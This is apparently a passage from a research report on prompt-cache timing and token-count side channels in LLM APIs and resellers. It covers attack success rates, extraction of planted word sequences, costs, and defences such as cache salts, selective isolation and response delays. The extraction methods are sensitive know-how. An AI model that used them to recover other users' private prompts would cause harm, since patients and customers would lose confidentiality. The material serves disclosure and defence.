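| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |

Average precision measures how well response times separate hits from misses. A perfect test scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 here. The figure for Replicate uses processing times the service reported, while the others use times the customer measured.

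At OpenAI and Microsoft, the sharing across customers affected only an embedding model. GPT-4o mini, the model Zheng and colleagues timed, shared its cache only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated. With the embedding models, the test also detected nothing until the first prompt had been sent 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services spread requests over several servers with separate caches. If so, an attacker would often miss a prompt that the victim had sent only once.

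DeepSeek's service reports how many tokens came from the cache, so the researchers could confirm that they had produced cache hits, but they detected no difference in response times.

Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out in February 2025.

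### From detecting a hit to stealing a prompt

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts token by token, but failed because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Their audit had only needed to distinguish thousands of cached tokens from none. Extraction is also hard because one wrong token ruins every later guess, and the attacker's own guesses are cached, which interferes with repeated measurements. They thought that prompts with a known template and slots for personal information might be easier to attack, which is the case InputSnatch covers.

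Coarse matching would still make the attack harder on some services. Zheng and colleagues give block sizes of 128 tokens for OpenAI and 64 for DeepSeek, compared with 16 in their own timing tests. A full field is about 25 tokens, so several could fall within one 128-token block. The attacker would then have to guess them all at once, unless the template had enough fixed text between them.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. The chat models in the audit cost 5 to 25 cents per million prompt tokens. The naive Bayes attack on the medical form made 1,086 guesses on average, so with 800-token prompts it would have cost 4 to 22 cents per victim.

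### When the timing signal is strong

*CacheSolidarity* compared models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The timing gap between cache hits and misses was negligible for the smallest model. Larger models had wider gaps, which also became visible with shorter prefixes. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gap on an Nvidia H100 than on the older A100, because the H100 processes uncached text more quickly. Heavy traffic hid the gap on both chips.

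Gu and colleagues tested several Llama models on Fireworks and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how exposed it was to timing attacks. This may be because commercial providers run larger models on more GPUs, which would shorten the extra delay on a cache miss. If so, model size alone is a poor guide to how exposed a commercial service is.

*Mirage* reimplemented InputSnatch's prefix-cache attack and tested it on 500 prompts, each containing a patient's name and medical condition. The attack recovered both in 59.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter model, 34.2% on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0% on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The original attack recovered only 12.5% of whole forms under realistic limits, but it had to find six fields without a complete list of possible answers.

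The settings in *Mirage* deliberately favoured the attacker. The server handled one request at a time, so other traffic could not disturb the measurements. Its cache matched single tokens, which gives the attacker the finest possible signal. The attacker also had a dictionary of 500 names and 500 conditions to choose from.

A busy service is unlikely to give an attacker all of these advantages. *Governing the KV Cache* notes that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts one-token blocks. *Mirage* runs its defence on a server that handles 16 requests at once, but does not report how well InputSnatch performs there without the defence. The 59.4% is therefore closer to a best case for the attacker than to an estimate for a live service.

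### How far providers' isolation reaches

Zheng and colleagues propose giving each user a separate cache as a defence, and Gu and colleagues recommend the same. Large providers also isolate caches, but usually between groups of users rather than individual users.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, checked the documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. OpenAI still separates caches by organisation. Anthropic now separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, although caches on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud are still separated by organisation. *CacheSolidarity* reports that Microsoft Azure separates caches by subscription and Google's Vertex AI by project.

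These rules separate a provider's direct customers, but not the people who use a customer's application. If a medical advice service sends every patient's form through one OpenAI organisation, all of its patients can share a cache, including an attacker who signs up as a patient. OpenAI's isolation would not stop the attack that Zheng and colleagues describe there, although its coarse matching would make the attack harder.

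Developers who run their own models can separate users with vLLM's cache salt, an extra value that the server includes in the hash of a prompt's first block. Each block's hash depends on the one before it, so prompts with different salts never share cache entries. vLLM added this option after the timing leak was disclosed as a security vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, but leaves it off by default. The application has to choose the salt and keep it secret, because an attacker who can send the victim's salt can match the victim's cache entries.

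A semantic cache matches requests by similarity, so a salt does not work for it. *Governing the KV Cache* points out that the operator has to restrict each search to the user's own entries instead.

### Resellers that put strangers in one cache

Many customers use models through a gateway or reseller, which gives each of them a separate account but often forwards their requests through one account at the model provider. The provider then treats them all as one customer and lets their requests share a cache.

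Sun and colleagues used four requests to test whether one customer could read cache entries created by another. Customer A sent a long random prompt, customer B sent the same prompt, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. If only the second and third requests used cached tokens, B had read an entry that A created.

The test covered five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None of them assigned customers to separate provider accounts by default. When two customers shared a provider account, all five gateways let one customer's request reuse the other's cached prompt, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models. In the OpenAI tests, when customer B sent a copy of customer A's prompt, the request reused 1,408 cached tokens.

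Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter, a large service that offers models from many providers. They selected 28 model labels, the names under which OpenRouter lists its models, from a weekly popularity ranking of closed chat models. Twelve labels allowed one customer's requests to read another customer's cached data on at least one route. These 12 accounted for 33.7% of the token volume of the models that met the selection criteria. One label showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. All the tests used the same pair of accounts, so another pair might have produced different results.

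A further test on one route suggests that the shared provider account is the cause. When customers used OpenRouter's own account, they read each other's entries in all five trials. When each customer supplied a separate provider key, they did so in none of five trials, although each could still reuse their own prompts.

Sun and colleagues mainly used the cached-token counts that the services reported, not response times. The few timings they had were nearly useless for telling cache hits from misses. *KeyPooling* therefore shows that resellers can undo isolation, but not that InputSnatch's timing method would work through them. An attacker who can see the counts doesn't need the timing method, because an exact count replaces the time analyzer and has no noise.

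On one commercial route, the researchers used these counts to recover a sequence of eight words they had planted, choosing among four known words at each position. Their own guesses created cache entries, so they also sent each guess after an opening the victim had never used. They compared the two counts to identify the tokens the victim had cached.

The experiment took 258 requests, including a control run without a victim. Two attempts with eight candidates per position had to stop because some replies did not use the expected cache entry. With 2,048 candidates, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests for eight words.

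Resellers cannot easily give every customer a separate provider account. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request. Sun and colleagues tried a workaround with OpenAI. The gateway put a secret value derived from the customer's identity into a field that influences caching. In all three trials, this stopped customers from reading each other's cache entries but still let each customer reuse their own. But OpenAI does not document the field as a security boundary, so it could change how the field behaves.

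### What isolation costs

Gu and colleagues expected per-user caches to retain most of the speed benefit, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. That holds for private conversations, but not for applications that put the same long instructions before every request. In *CacheSolidarity*'s tests, isolation caused no performance penalty when users repeated only their own prompts, but it removed every cache hit when all the reuse was between users.

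*Mirage* found that isolation raised the median time to first token (TTFT) of a 14-billion-parameter model by 44% to 46% on ordinary public prompts. When 64 users of an 8-billion-parameter model sent prompts that began with the same long text and the server was close to capacity, TTFT more than tripled, from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds, because the server had to process that text again for each user.

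A provider can reduce the cost of isolation by sharing the fixed instructions and isolating only what follows them. Sun and colleagues modelled this with 5,713 requests that began with the long instructions of AI agents. Compared with unrestricted sharing, full isolation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much, while isolating only the private part cost 1.7% to 2.5% more. *Governing the KV Cache* estimates by extrapolation that this approach keeps 93% of the speed benefit for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. vLLM would need a new setting to apply its salt from partway through a prompt.

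To benefit, the developer of the medical form would have to move as much fixed text as possible in front of the patient's age, because everything after the first private token belongs to the private part. The shared part must also end at a block boundary. Otherwise its last block would contain the first private tokens, and an attacker could still test guesses against them.

### Isolating only what several users reuse

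*CacheSolidarity* describes a defence that automatically decides where sharing should stop. The server records which user created each cache block. When a second user reuses those blocks, the server flags the point where the two prompts diverge. After that, users can reuse blocks past the flag only if they created them.

In the medical service, the server would normally flag the end of the shared template when it received the second patient's form. Later patients would still reuse the template, but an attacker's guess at another patient's age would always miss the cache.

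The defence increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30% compared with full isolation. It protected about 96% of the prompts that contained private information in four public datasets. The rest either had private information in the first block, where there is no earlier block to flag, or were recovered by an attacker who guessed correctly on the first try. *CacheSolidarity* recommends full isolation where these failures are unacceptable.

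To save more computation, the server can turn the protection off when heavy traffic makes cache hits and misses hard to tell apart by response time. This is safe only if the attacker has no other source of information. A service that also reports cached-token counts would reveal hits even under heavy traffic.

### Delaying replies when someone starts guessing

*Mirage* leaves the cache shared and hides the time saved. It uses the same kind of score as its semantic-cache defence, but this one counts each user's new continuations of a sensitive beginning, such as the template of a medical form. The score shrinks by only 0.5% a second. With the default settings, the service answers the first continuation normally. A second one soon afterwards pushes the score over the threshold, and the service starts to delay that user's replies.

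The delay makes a hit take as long as a slow miss. *Mirage* estimates the current distribution of miss times and holds the first token until about 97% of misses would have produced theirs, plus a safety margin. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, because delaying only the first would let the others pile up and arrive in a burst.

The defence cut InputSnatch's success rate to 0.4% or less on all three models. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a first request still took 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418. The defence adds no GPU work, so the server can handle as much traffic as before.

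Honest users can trigger the delay too, but it lasts only a fraction of a second. A patient who corrects a symptom and resubmits the form a minute later, for example, would score about 1.7, above the threshold of 1.

Deciding whose requests to score together is harder. When *Mirage* kept one score for all users, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests in a stress test. Separate scores reduced this to zero in a simulation, but they also appear to give an attacker one undelayed guess per account. The defence therefore depends on making it difficult to open many accounts. It also doesn't stop leaks through token counts, which a service would have to hide separately.

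### Rate limits and random delays

Zheng and colleagues also suggest limiting how often users can send requests. The limit in their experiment was too high to hinder the attack. A limit of ten requests a minute would have allowed 50 guesses in five minutes instead of more than 1,000. But an attacker with several accounts could make more guesses, and checking whether one person's details are in the cache may take only one request.

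Their other suggestions are to make all replies take the same time, add random delays, or turn off streaming. Equal times remove the signal but give up the faster replies that caching provides. Random delays are less reliable. *Mirage* compared ways of choosing the delay by how well a classifier could still separate hits from misses after 20 measurements, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Delays drawn at random from recent miss times scored 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the method that waits as long as a slow miss.

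Turning off streaming helps only if the attacker cannot request a single output token, which is the method Gu and colleagues used. An application with a fixed reply format could refuse such requests. The total time would then include generating the rest of the reply, whose length varies between requests.
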